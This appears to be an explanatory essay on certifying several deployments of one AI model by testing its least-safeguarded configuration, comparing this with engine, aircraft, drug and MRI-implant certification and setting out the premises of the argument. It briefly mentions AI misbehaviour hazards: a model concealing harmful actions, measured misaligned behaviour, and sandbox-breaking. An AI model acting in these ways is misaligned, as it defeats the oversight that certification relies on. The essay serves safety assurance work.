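# Worst-case configuration arguments for certifying a family of AI deployments

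## AI deployments that share a model but differ in safeguards

A worst-case configuration argument is a way to certify several deployments of one AI model together. The developer tests the deployment with the fewest safeguards, shows that it is acceptably safe, and infers that the deployments with more safeguards are at least as safe. This kind of argument became practically relevant in 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI each offered one version of a model to the public and another, with looser restrictions, to vetted customers.

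### Configurations, safeguards and hazards

A large language model consists of its weights, the numbers fixed by training. Users interact with the weights only through layers of software and rules, most of which the developer can change without retraining. A configuration is one setting of everything the developer places on or around the model when deploying it. A safeguard is any part of a configuration meant to reduce the chance or severity of harm. A family is the set of configurations to which a single safety claim applies.

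Classifiers are the safeguard that users notice most. Anthropic's June 2026 model announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, describes them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. They also detect jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model past its restrictions. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer. The developer separately configures what happens after a classifier raises a flag. The deployment can return a refusal or use a fallback, which sends the flagged request to a different and usually less capable model. A configuration with a fallback therefore contains at least two models, and a user may get answers from both in one conversation.

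Other components are less visible. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and it may include safety instructions. Tools such as web search or code execution determine what the model can do besides produce text. Access conditions, which include vetting and record-keeping, determine who may use the model and on what terms. With the June models, for example, Anthropic began to require that it retain all traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. This rule is a safeguard even though it does not change any single answer.

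The last component, the training variant, changes the model's weights. Developers train their models to refuse some harmful requests. They can also produce a version without that training, called a helpful-only model, to find out what the model could do if it never refused. They can also train a variant to refuse less in only one field.

A hazard is one specified kind of harm, and evaluators measure the risk of each hazard separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the company's tests, includes three quite different hazards. In the first, the model gives people with basic technical training significant help in making known chemical or biological weapons. In the second, it replaces the rare experts whom a well-funded team would need to make a novel weapon. In the third, which involves no malicious user, a model trusted with sensitive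 assets takes harmful actions and conceals them. A biology classifier is directly relevant to the first two hazards but not obviously relevant to the third. A claim that one configuration is safer than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the hazard.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for the particular setting where people will use it. A safety case has four parts. The objectives state what "safe enough" means; in the paper's illustrative sketch, a yearly probability of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths is unacceptable. The arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The developer bears the burden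 of proof because the starting assumption is that the system is unsafe.

Scope is the part of a safety case that matters most for a family of deployments. Buhl and colleagues include the architecture, training process, safeguards and terms of access in the scope. A case written for a model with a certain filter and group of users does not automatically cover the same model without the filter or with a wider group. They also say a safety case applies to an individual system, unlike the company-wide policies that developers call safety frameworks. Two configurations with the same weights can count as one system or as two, so a developer who wants a single case for both has to justify treating them as one.

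### Claude Fable and Claude Mythos

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released on September 1, 2026, have the same weights. Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block tasks in dual-use fields, chiefly biology and cybersecurity, where the same knowledge serves both legitimate work and attacks. Mythos is for individuals and organisations that Anthropic has vetted, for whom the company relaxes some of those safeguards. At launch, Anthropic did this for the life sciences through its Life Sciences Verification Program, and it planned to do the same for cybersecurity "in the near future" through a Cyber Verification Program.

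The announcement of the first pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, describes what happens when a classifier flags a Fable user's request, such as one for help exploiting a software flaw. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in Fable's place, and the user is notified of the switch. The June classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (harvesting a model's answers to train a rival). Anthropic's early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions, and the company considered Fable's performance in those sessions effectively the same as that of Mythos. The two configurations therefore differ in a small share of sessions, but these include the ones that a misuse assessment is about.

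"Mythos" was never the name of a single configuration. In June Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for members of Project Glasswing, its programme for cyber defenders and operators of critical infrastructure. For a planned group of biology researchers it intended to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards and keep the cyber ones. Together with the helpful-only version that its testers use, this gives at least four configurations:

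| Configuration, June 2026 | Users | Cyber safeguards | Biology and chemistry safeguards | Training to refuse harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | General public | On | On | Yes |
| Mythos 5 for cyber defenders | Project Glasswing members | Off | On | Yes |
| Mythos 5 for biology | Selected researchers (planned) | On | Off | Yes |
| Helpful-only version | Testers | Off | Off | No |

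The September system card describes the restrictions on Mythos 5.1 inconsistently. Anthropic writes in the introduction that Mythos relaxes "certain" safeguards, but in a passage on test methods it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards" and as reflecting the model's underlying capabilities. The second description is too strong if "safeguard" includes refusal training, because Mythos 5.1 still refuses malicious coding requests at rates comparable to other recent Claude models. That description may fit a copy that Anthropic's testers ran with every classifier switched off. That copy would be a different configuration from the one a vetted biologist receives, and a safety case would have to specify which configuration the evidence concerns.

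Anthropic tested different versions of the model for different hazards. For known biological weapons, it took several scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, a copy saved partway through training and without refusal training, because refusals would have made the model look less capable than it was. For novel weapons, it ran the automated tests on the final Mythos 5.1. Even the helpful-only snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the biology tasks, but Anthropic judged the effect too small to change its conclusions.

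Every Claude Enterprise customer can also use the less filtered model, Mythos 5.1, but only through Claude Security, a product that scans the customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Limiting access to this single purpose partly substitutes for the vetting used elsewhere, so the deployment doesn't fit well in a table that lists safeguards as on or off.

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), dated November 9, describes the newest pair as again sharing one underlying model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on the Fable side, but the details of those safeguards have changed. Fable 5.2 hands flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to the newer Opus 5, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*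 (2026). In early testing, Fable 5.2's classifiers blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1's.

OpenAI sorts its customers in a similar way through Daybreak, a programme for cyber defenders that gained two access tiers in August 2026 (OpenAI, *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). The Blue tier gives approved defenders general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards tailored to authorised defensive work (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). For the Red tier, OpenAI trained a separate variant of Sol called GPT-5.6-Cyber, which refuses fewer high-risk requests (Engadget, *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*). In November the company added *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which it trained to find exploitable vulnerabilities while staying within the scope that researchers set.

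### The number of configurations

If a developer can switch each of *n* safeguards on or off independently, the family has 2ⁿ configurations. Three safeguards give eight configurations and ten give 1,024. Safeguards with more than two settings make the family larger still, because the total is the product of the numbers of settings. If one of the ten safeguards has four settings (off, refuse outright, or fall back to either of two older models), the total rises to 2,048. Assessing each configuration for each of five hazards would take 5,120 separate judgements with ten on/off safeguards.

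More configurations are in use than the two product names, though no developer sells 1,024 versions of a model and many of the combinations would be useless. Anthropic offers Fable on its own site, where a system prompt adds safety instructions, and to software developers who supply their own prompts and tools. Anthropic retains no data from some business customers, while others accept the 30-day rule. These differences can occur in any combination.

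The doubling matters mainly because safeguards can affect one another. A classifier tuned on one training variant's answers may miss another variant's phrasing, and a system prompt may change how often requests reach the fallback model. Where such interactions are possible, testing two safeguards separately does not establish their combined effect. If each safeguard instead lowered the risk by a fixed amount regardless of the others, a tester could run eleven tests on a family with ten safeguards, one with everything off and one with each safeguard on by itself, and calculate the other 1,013 results.

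Updates may then require the developer to re-examine evidence it has already gathered. A new version of one classifier affects every configuration in which that classifier is on, which is 512 of the 1,024 in the family, and new weights affect all of them. Anthropic released new weights in this line on June 9, September 1 and November 9, at intervals of twelve and ten weeks. Buhl and colleagues allow for some change by building a margin into the scope, such as a year's worth of expected gains from better prompting and supporting software. They require a new safety case once the system exceeds that margin, which can happen quickly with a new generation of weights.

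Safeguards also change between releases. In June the US government restricted access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of concern about their capabilities. It lifted the limits on Fable after Anthropic added classifiers that block more cybersecurity tasks, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, while Mythos 5 returned to a smaller group of users. Even if the weights stayed the same, the available configurations changed. Documents also go out of date as safeguards change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has a changelog dated two days after the card, and one entry concerns an earlier text that described only the initial version of the safeguard on work to develop frontier language models.

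A developer can assess one configuration thoroughly and infer the rest. It picks the least-restricted variant, the member of the family with the fewest or weakest safeguards, whether customers use it or testers built it for the purpose. This variant is the bounding case, meaning that its result should be at least as bad as that of every other member. If the result is acceptable, the developer concludes that every member is acceptable. This inference is called the dominance argument. It reduces the number of assessments per hazard from 1,024 to one, and the assessment remains valid if the developer later changes a classifier that the bounding case lacks. The argument assumes monotonicity, meaning that adding a safeguard never raises the risk in question.

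In June, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and wrote that Fable 5's level "will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. A dominance argument needs the stronger claim that Fable is no worse. For some other hazards, a dominance argument can't work because the least-restricted variant would fail. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as capable of significantly helping people with basic training to make known biological weapons, so the case for Fable on that hazard has to rest on its safeguards. Each of Mythos's two configurations also keeps a safeguard that the other drops, so the natural bounding case for the whole June family is the helpful-only version, which no customer uses.

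## How other industries certify a family by testing its worst member

Manufacturers of engines, aircraft, medicines and medical implants also have more product versions than they can test individually. Their regulators accept tests of a few versions as evidence about the rest, under written conditions. The conditions for engines and aircraft are binding US regulations, but those for medicines and implants are guidance, so an applicant may propose another method that satisfies the law.

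| Product family | What the applicant tests | What the applicant infers | Basis for the inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diesel engines | The version that injects the most fuel per cylinder | Every engine in the family meets the emission limits | Fuel volume as a stand-in for emissions, subject to engineering judgement |
| Loading conditions of a transport aircraft | Selected combinations of weight and balance | The aircraft also complies at other combinations | A reasonable inference from the tested combinations |
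| Strengths and pack sizes of a medicine | Both extremes | Everything in between is as stable as the extremes | A demonstration that the tested versions are the extremes |
| Metal implants in MRI scanners | A set chosen by physical reasoning and sampling | No version heats appreciably more than the reported worst case | A search that takes resonance into account |

### Diesel engines

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies diesel engines for tractors, excavators and similar equipment by family, under part 1039 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In the July 2026 text of the online edition (eCFR), a manufacturer divides its products into families of engines that it expects to have similar emissions throughout their useful life. Engines in a family must normally share up to ten features, including fuel, cooling system, combustion chamber design, exhaust treatment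 and numerical emission limit.

The manufacturer then selects a configuration to test. By default, section 1039.235 requires the one that injects the most fuel per cylinder per combustion cycle at the point of maximum torque. If two configurations tie, the manufacturer tests the one with the higher fuelling rate at rated speed. Fuel volume is used as a proxy for emissions because the manufacturer knows the fuel volume from the design but can learn the emissions only from a test.

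If engineering judgement indicates that a configuration other than the one the proxy selects is more likely to exceed a limit, or to come closer to one, the manufacturer must test that configuration instead. The manufacturer must also consider all the exhaust constituents, especially nitrogen oxides and particulate matter, because the engine that emits the most of one pollutant may not emit the most of another. The parallel regulation for highway engines, eCFR's *Testing requirements for certification*, uses the same fuel proxy for pollutants but lets the manufacturer test a different engine for fuel consumption.

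EPA considers the whole family compliant if every tested engine is at or below the limits, but the whole family fails if any tested engine exceeds the limit for any pollutant. The manufacturer must also certify unconditionally that every engine in the family complies, so it remains responsible for the engines it didn't test.

To check the manufacturer's choice, EPA may test other engines from the family, set their adjustable parameters anywhere within the physically possible range, and require the manufacturer to test a second engine. A general regulation on engine testing, which the compliance publisher J. J. Keller reproduces, lists what to consider when no better information is available: maximum fuelling rate, maximum load, maximum speed in use and highest sales volume. Sales volume doesn't affect how much a single engine emits, but a best-selling engine contributes more to total pollution.

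A manufacturer that wants to add a configuration to a certified family must first amend its application. It must show that the original test engine is still appropriate for the enlarged family or submit new test data. It may start production as soon as it sends the amendment, but if EPA later finds that the new engines don't comply, the manufacturer may have to recall them at its own expense.

The engine rules also cover engines whose emissions peak partway through their life. Because emissions change as an engine ages, the manufacturer adjusts the result from a nearly new engine by a deterioration factor. The usual calculation assumes that emissions are highest at the start or end of the engine's useful life. In some engines, however, emissions rise until maintenance, drop and rise again, and the manufacturer must then use the highest point. Suppose the limit is 0.40 grams per kilowatt-hour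 and an engine emits 0.30 when new, 0.42 just before maintenance and 0.36 at the end of its life. Comparing the end points gives a factor of 0.06, so the engine would pass at 0.36, but using the peak gives a factor of 0.12, so it fails at 0.42.

### Transport aircraft

An aircraft carries different amounts of fuel, passengers and cargo on different flights. Each load changes the total weight and the centre of gravity, the point at which the aircraft would balance. The family here is the set of loading conditions for one aircraft type.

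Section 25.21 of Title 14, *Proof of compliance*, requires an aircraft to meet each flight requirement at each appropriate combination of weight and centre of gravity within the range the applicant wants certified. The applicant can show this by testing an aircraft of that type, or by using calculations that are based on such tests and equally accurate. The applicant must also systematically investigate each probable combination "if compliance cannot be reasonably inferred from combinations investigated". This is the eCFR text as of August 6, 2026, and the section was last amended in 2014.

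An aircraft manufacturer starts with a stricter requirement than an engine manufacturer, which tests one configuration by default and may have to test more if EPA asks. The aircraft manufacturer must provide evidence for every probable combination and can leave one out only if a reasonable inference covers it. The section doesn't define a reasonable inference, so the applicant has to argue from flight mechanics. For example, if an aircraft climbs well enough at its maximum weight, an engineer can usually infer that it also climbs well enough at a lower weight with the same engines in the same air.

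The centre of gravity is harder to deal with because neither end of its range is worse for every requirement. Moving it forward increases the control force the pilot needs to raise the nose, while moving it aft makes the aircraft less stable. An applicant that tested only the forward limit would learn little about stability. eCFR's *Center of gravity limits* requires the applicant to establish extreme forward and aft limits for each practicably separable operating condition. Neither limit may lie outside the range in which the applicant has shown compliance with every applicable flight requirement.

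Section 25.21 also requires the applicant to keep weight, loading, airspeed, power and wind within acceptable tolerances of their critical values during flight tests, wherever those parameters are critical for the test. A pass at a less demanding weight would be weak evidence of how the aircraft performs at the critical weight.

If an aircraft meets the requirements only with the help of an automatic system, such as one that augments stability, the applicant must also show compliance with two separate sections on control systems. An aircraft that handles poorly without the system can still qualify, but only with evidence about the system as well as the airframe. Similarly, for known biological weapons, Claude Fable can qualify with the help of its classifiers, but this requires evidence about the classifiers as well as the model.

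An applicant can't always avoid a test by narrowing the certificate. For aircraft under 60,000 pounds, or with reversible flight controls, the section covers certain icing conditions even if the applicant does not seek certification to fly in them. The aircraft must still meet many of the flight requirements in those conditions, so that a crew that encounters them can leave safely.

### Medicines and the choice between one extreme and two

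Drug manufacturers store batches of a product and test them at intervals to see how its quality changes with time, temperature, humidity and light. A full study covers every strength and pack size. Guideline Q1D from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which writes common guidelines for drug regulators, describes a way to reduce this work. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published its version as *Q1D Bracketing and Matrixing Designs for Stability Testing of New Drug Substances* (2003).

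FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) both call the reduced design bracketing. The manufacturer tests only the extremes of certain design factors, such as strength, container size or fill, but tests them at every time point. The design assumes that the extremes represent the stability of everything between them.

The guideline's sample table, which the pharmaceutical blog genericflowchart (2016) reproduces, has three strengths (50, 75 and 100 mg), three container sizes (15, 100 and 500 ml) and three batches of each strength. A full study would test all 27 combinations. The bracketing study tests 12, covering only the lowest and highest strengths in the smallest and largest containers, for all three batches. The manufacturer infers the results for the other 15, including every combination with the 75 mg strength.

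The FDA and EMA don't consider the design appropriate if the manufacturer cannot show that the selected strengths or containers are the extremes. For bottles, the manufacturer needs to know how volume affects stability, not just that the 500 ml bottle is the largest of the three. If moisture passing through the wall spoils the medicine, the smallest bottle is likely to do worst, because it has more wall per millilitre than a larger bottle of the same shape and thickness.

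Testing both extremes requires less prior knowledge than testing one. An engine manufacturer that tests only one end of the fuel scale has to know which end produces the highest emissions. A drug manufacturer that tests both the small and the large bottle can rely on the worse result without knowing in advance which bottle protects the medicine better.

Let *r*(*x*) be the risk at setting *x* on a scale that runs from *a* to *b*. If the risk never falls as *x* increases, which is the monotonicity that a dominance argument assumes, one test at *b* is enough:

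*r*(*x*) ≤ *r*(*b*) for every *x* between *a* and *b*.

If the tester doesn't know whether the risk rises or falls along the scale, it has to test both ends:

*r*(*x*) ≤ max(*r*(*a*), *r*(*b*)).

The two-ended bound also holds if the risk falls and then rises, because the highest value is still at one of the ends. It can fail if the risk peaks between them, and repeating the tests at *a* and *b* would never reveal that peak.

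The extra protection requires more tests as the number of factors grows. One factor has two extremes, two factors have four combinations of extremes (as in the sample table), and ten factors have 1,024. For a family of AI deployments with ten on/off safeguards, testing every combination of extremes would mean testing the whole family.

Q1D also covers matrixing, in which the manufacturer tests a selected subset of the samples at each time point. It is a form of sampling and doesn't require the manufacturer to identify a worst case. FDA treats bracketing and matrixing as based on different principles and asks for careful scientific justification before a manufacturer combines them.

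ICH is replacing Q1D with a single consolidated guideline, *Stability Testing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2025), which it released for consultation in April 2025. The draft moves bracketing to its first annex, according to a newsletter from the consultancy The FDA Group. EMA's *ICH Q1 guideline on stability testing of drug substances and drug products* describes the consolidated version as superseding the earlier series, which includes Q1D. The changeover may not be complete, because EMA's *ICH Q1D Bracketing and matrixing designs for stability testing of drug substances* was still labeled "current effective version" in June 2026.

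### Implants in MRI scanners

A magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanner sends radio waves through the patient's body. A metal implant picks up some of the waves' energy and can heat the tissue around it. Many implants come in a large number of versions, such as stents of different lengths or spinal rods with different numbers of screws. It seems natural to test the largest version, which contains the most metal, and assume that the others heat less.

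FDA's *Assessment of Radiofrequency-Induced Heating in the Magnetic Resonance (MR) Environment* (2016) explains why this assumption is unsafe. It concerns passive devices, which work without electrical power, and warns that their geometry can affect heating "in an unknown manner". FDA still listed this guidance as final in May 2026, but the older general guidance it refers to has changed. Mulero's *FDA Updates Guidance on Devices in the Magnetic Resonance Environment* (2019) reported a draft replacement, and the general advice is now in FDA's *Testing and Labeling Medical Devices for Safety*.

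#### Why the largest implant may not be the hottest

A long piece of metal in a radio field works like an antenna. The field drives an electric current back and forth along the metal, and at certain lengths the current builds up strongly, an effect called resonance. *Modeling and measurement of lead tip heating and resonant length* defines the resonant length of an implanted wire as the length at which it heats most, and notes that this can equal half the wavelength of the radio waves.

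The wavelength depends on the scanner and on the material around the implant. A common type of scanner has a magnetic field of 1.5 tesla (T) and uses radio waves of about 64 MHz, which are about 4.7 metres long in air. In a material with relative permittivity ε, a measure of its response to electric fields, the wavelength shrinks by a factor of about √ε. *Age Matters*, a study of heart-device leads, used a gel with ε = 88 in place of tissue. Since √88 is about 9.4, the wavelength in the gel is about 50 cm, and half a wavelength is about 25 cm. A 3 T scanner uses twice the frequency, which halves these lengths.

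FDA gives almost the same half-wavelengths inside a patient, about 25 cm at 1.5 T and 12 cm at 3 T. Implants between half a wavelength and a full wavelength long can heat more than twice as much as the background. The risk can therefore peak at an intermediate length and fall for longer implants. In *Age Matters*, the lead that heated most was 25 cm long, close to the calculated half-wavelength of 24.5 cm. Such leads belong to powered devices, which the 2016 guidance doesn't cover, but the physical effect is the same.

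Heinrich, Reinhold and colleagues (2020), in *MRI following scoliosis surgery?*, found that a passive implant can heat most at an intermediate length. They placed pairs of metal spinal rods in gel and scanned them for 15 minutes at 1.5 T and at 3 T. The rods came in six lengths from 130 to 430 mm, and the longer ones carried more screws. At 3 T, the 200 mm construct heated significantly more than the 130 mm construct and those of 300 mm or longer. The shortest and longest constructs did not differ significantly from each other. A bracketing study would have tested only those two and missed the hottest construct.

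Adding metal cross-links between the two rods also reduced the heating in this experiment, lowering the average temperature rise at 3 T from 0.50 to 0.35 °C. The practical danger was small in every case, since the largest rise was 1.3 °C. The study covers only one product line, but it shows that the construct that heats the most is not necessarily the longest or the one with the most parts.

*Retrospective analysis of RF heating measurements of passive medical implants* (2018) found a similar pattern across products. It covered test reports from 86 submissions to the FDA, including data on 56 stents. Heating was greatest in stents about 100 mm long in 3 T scanners and in stents more than 150 mm long in 1.5 T scanners. A manufacturer that used one field strength to choose its worst-case stent could therefore have chosen the wrong stent for the other field strength.

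Size still helps predict heating. The same analysis found that heating tended to increase with length once the reviewers allowed for the strength of the local radio field. Cox, Jagan and Rajan (2021), in *Statistical analysis of temperature rise in passive medical implants*, found that an implant's main length affected its heating while its other dimensions had little effect, though they called their conclusions tentative because the data set was small. Even length may explain little of the heating among small implants. Song, Iacono and colleagues, in *Retrospective Analysis of Data in RF Heating Tests*, saw no clear dependence on length in interim data on 55 small implants. A manufacturer can use length to predict heating, but it has to compare the length with the wavelength.

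A stronger scanner isn't always the worse case either. *Classification Scheme of Heating Risk during MRI Scans* found that 3 T scans were generally worse than 1.5 T scans for joint implants, with one hip implant as an exception. *A narrative review of current and emerging MRI safety issues* gives the riskiest wire lengths as 25–30 cm at 1.5 T, 10–15 cm at 3 T and 5–7 cm at 7 T, and concludes that a 3 T scan may sometimes be the safer one. The standards body ASTM, in the 2011 edition of its standard heating test, cautions against applying results from one field strength to another. FDA therefore asks for a separate worst case for each scan condition on the label.

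#### How a manufacturer searches for the worst case

FDA recommends that the manufacturer search for the hottest configuration instead of guessing it from device size. The manufacturer first states the scan conditions it wants on the label and sets the largest temperature rise it will accept over 15 minutes. It then describes the full set of possible configurations, including the materials and the limits of each dimension. A device with three dimensions and 100 options for each has a million configurations. The manufacturer narrows the full set to a test set and explains how. Finally, it finds the hottest member of the test set by measurement or with a computer model that it has validated against measurements.

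An implant's heating during an MRI scan can change significantly when one of its dimensions changes by about a tenth of a wavelength, so FDA recommends assessing lengths in steps of about 5 cm for 1.5 T and 2.4 cm for 3 T. For the range of spinal rods that Heinrich and colleagues studied, this means assessing about 14 lengths at 3 T instead of two.

For screws, the FDA advises manufacturers to consider all lengths, all holes and all possible directions, because they can't identify the worst arrangement from length alone. Parts in electrical contact can also change each other's heating, so the manufacturer should normally assess the whole assembly. It may assess parts separately only if they aren't electrically connected and it can show that each heats independently of the others.

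To find out which other dimensions matter, the manufacturer can test each one at its minimum and maximum while holding the rest at their average values. If the heating changes by less than 5%, the manufacturer may be able to fix that dimension at one value. Like bracketing, this check can miss a peak between the two ends. For the spinal rods at 3 T, it might have suggested that length was unimportant, a mistake that the recommended length steps protect against.

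FDA illustrates the method with a hypothetical system for repairing fractures. Its plates range from 50 to 250 mm in 5 mm steps and come in two widths. Each plate takes 5 to 20 screws, which are 15 to 25 mm long and can point in different directions. Plate width, screw direction and plate bending each change the heating by less than 5%, so the manufacturer fixes all three and keeps the slightly hotter width. That leaves 41 plate lengths and 16 screw counts, or 656 combinations, each with a continuous range of screw lengths.

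The manufacturer then models a random sample of these versions. FDA estimates the sample size as *N* = 4/ε², where ε is now the acceptable uncertainty in the average heating. An uncertainty of 10% gives 4/0.1² = 400 models. To check that 400 is enough, the manufacturer randomly divides the results into 25 groups of 16 and averages each group. In the example, these averages have a standard deviation of 0.31 °C, which is less than 10% of the overall average of 3.5 °C, so the manufacturer can stop sampling. It reports the 99th percentile of the 400 results as the highest heating.

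The reported figure is not a strict upper bound, since about four of the 400 models can be hotter. The check for when to stop sampling is also based on the average, although safety depends on the hottest versions. A random sample of 400 has a 98% chance of including at least one unusually hot version if 1% of all versions are unusually hot, but only a 33% chance if 0.1% are. FDA acknowledges that a larger sample will probably produce a higher maximum and advises manufacturers to choose the percentile based on the risk heating poses for their device.

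FDA also describes importance sampling, which concentrates the tests where high heating is most likely. Understanding resonance is most useful here because it indicates which lengths need the most testing. If the worst result still exceeds the manufacturer's limit, the manufacturer can estimate heating in an actual patient, which may be substantially lower than in gel, or restrict the scan conditions on the label.

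### Mechanism, measurement and justification

All four rules depend on a known mechanism that connects the product's design to the hazard, and on a variable that the applicant can measure before testing, such as fuel volume, weight, container size or length. The variable is of little use without the mechanism. For example, implant length is easy to measure, but ranking implants by length can give the wrong order until the manufacturer compares length with the wavelength.

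The applicant also has to justify the selection. An engine manufacturer must describe the engines it tested and explain why it chose them. A drug manufacturer must show that it tested the extremes, and FDA expects an implant manufacturer to describe the algorithm and parameters it used to narrow the full set. An aircraft manufacturer that can't support an inference has to investigate the missing combinations. The burden is on the applicant, as it is in a safety case.

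The number of active safeguards is the easiest variable to use for the Fable and Mythos family, but the mechanism that links it to risk is clearer for misuse than for harmful actions by the model itself. A developer that doesn't know whether more safeguards raise or lower the risk can't rely on a single test of the helpful-only version. Bracketing would add a test of Fable, the version with the most safeguards. The two tests would still not cover the Mythos configuration for biologists if the risk peaked there.

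## The dominance argument and its premises

A dominance argument extends one test result to untested configurations. It needs four premises, only one of which is about the test result. The most demanding premise is monotonicity, which fails even in some systems much simpler than a language model.

### The argument in symbols

Let *c* be any configuration in the family and *c*⋆ the least-restricted variant. The context of use, *u*, covers everything relevant that the developer doesn't set, such as the users' skills and intentions, the tasks they bring and the number of attempts they make. *R*ₕ(*c*, *u*) is the risk of hazard *h* when people use configuration *c* in context *u*, and *t* is the highest acceptable risk. The premises are:

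1. Order: every member of the family is at least as restricted as *c*⋆.
2. Monotonicity: more restriction never raises the risk. If *c* is at least as restricted as *c*′, then *R*ₕ(*c*, *u*) ≤ *R*ₕ(*c*′, *u*) in every context *u*.
3. Context: the testers ran *c*⋆ in a context *u*⋆ that is either the one in which people will use the whole family or the worst one for *c*⋆. Either way, *R*ₕ(*c*⋆, *u*) ≤ *R*ₕ(*c*⋆, *u*⋆) for every context *u* in which people will use a member.
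4. Measurement: the tests drew out the model's full abilities and showed that *R*ₕ(*c*⋆, *u*⋆) ≤ *t*.

For every member of the family, it follows that

*R*ₕ(*c*, *u*) ≤ *R*ₕ(*c*⋆, *u*) ≤ *R*ₕ(*c*⋆, *u*⋆) ≤ *t*.

Order and monotonicity together justify the step from *c* to *c*⋆. The context premise justifies the step from *u* to *u*⋆, and the measurement premise justifies the comparison with *t*.

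The argument needs only that no member is worse than *c*⋆, which is a weaker condition than monotonicity. If the risk is 4 with no safeguards, 2 with one and 3 with two, monotonicity fails between one safeguard and two, but *c*⋆ is still the worst member. But a developer that hasn't tested the other members can't know that the risks follow this pattern, so it needs a general reason to believe that none of them is worse than *c*⋆, and that reason is usually monotonicity.

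*The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) distinguishes deductive steps in an assurance case (a safety case generalised to any property of a system), which prove their conclusion if the premises are true, from inductive steps, which only support it strongly. The chain of inequalities is deductive, but the developer's support for each premise is inductive. Small doubts about the premises add up, so if an evaluator is 95% confident in each of the four, the probability that all of them hold could be as low as 80%.

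Rushby gives an example of an assumption that is easy to leave out. An engineer may argue that a system is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in transition between them, but this holds only if the aircraft has no other modes. The order premise similarly requires a complete list of the family's members. If a business customer connects the model to a tool the developer never considered, the argument may not cover the resulting configuration.

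Rushby also discusses claims that make no sense unless another claim is true, as *x*/*y* > 3 makes no sense if *y* is zero. Monotonicity likewise makes no sense without a definition of "more restricted". The developer can't define it as "less risky", because monotonicity would then be true by definition and the order premise would already assume that no member is riskier than *c*⋆. The definition has to use a property the developer can check without measuring the risk, like the fuel volume of a diesel engine.

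### What happens when a premise is false

An invented example shows how each premise can fail. Suppose the limit is 5 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, and testers measure 4 for *c*⋆. The public configuration adds a filter that stops half of the harmful answers, so its risk is 2 if all the premises hold. In each row of the table, one premise is false, and the public configuration exceeds the limit even though the testers still measure 4 for *c*⋆.

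| False premise | What is different | Measured risk of *c*⋆ | Actual risk of the public configuration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The public configuration has a search tool that *c*⋆ lacks | 4 | 6 |
| Monotonicity | The filter hands flagged requests to an older model that gives more harmful answers | 4 | 8 |
| Context | Public users rephrase and retry failed requests, but the testers sent each request once | 4 | 7 |
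| Measurement | The testers' prompts drew out only part of the model's ability | 4 | 9 |

In the order example, the search tool raises the risk of the unfiltered model from 4 to 12, and the filter halves it to 6. The filter works as intended, but the public configuration has an extra capability as well as an extra safeguard, so it isn't simply more restricted than *c*⋆. For a similar reason, neither of the two Mythos configurations of June 2026 can serve as *c*⋆ for the other.

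In the monotonicity example, the filter flags 500 of the 1,000 requests and sends them to an older fallback model. That model gives 12 harmful answers per 1,000 requests, so it gives 6 here. The main model handles the other 500 at its usual rate of 4 per 1,000 and gives 2, for a total of 8. The older model may be less capable in general, but it still makes the deployment worse if it refuses less reliably.

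In the context example, retrying raises the risk of *c*⋆ to 14, and the filter halves it to 7. This premise needs particular attention because developers tend to give their least-restricted configurations to their most carefully vetted customers. A low rate of misuse among the biologists who use Mythos would be weak evidence about Fable, which anyone can use. The developer needs to test *c*⋆ with someone who uses it as a determined member of the public would.

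In the measurement example, better prompts would have revealed a risk of 18, which the filter reduces to 9. Refusals, like weak prompts, can hide a model's abilities. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot largely avoids refusals, but it can stand in for the final model only if later training added little relevant ability.

The conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. If the search tool had raised the unfiltered risk only to 8, the public configuration would have had a risk of 4 and met the limit. The developer would have been right by luck, since its evidence didn't rule out the higher figure. A failed test is also inconclusive, because the filter might still bring the public configuration within the limit.

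### Coherent systems

Reliability engineers build monotonicity into their definition of a sensible system. Birnbaum, Esary and Saunders gave a full account of this definition in 1961, and Esary and Marshall (1963), in *System Structure and the Existence of a System Life*, state it briefly. A system has *n* components, each of which either works (1) or has failed (0). The vector *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) records the state of every component. The structure function φ(*x*) equals 1 if the whole system works in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The system is coherent if

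φ(1, …, 1) = 1,

φ(0, …, 0) = 0, and

φ(*x*) ≥ φ(*y*) whenever *x*ᵢ ≥ *y*ᵢ for every component *i*.

The last condition means that repairing or improving a component never makes the system worse. Kochar, Mukerjee and Samaniego (1999), in *The “Signature” of a Coherent System and Its Application to Comparisons*, also require every component to have some effect on the system. They regard a system that isn't coherent as fundamentally flawed and in need of alteration.

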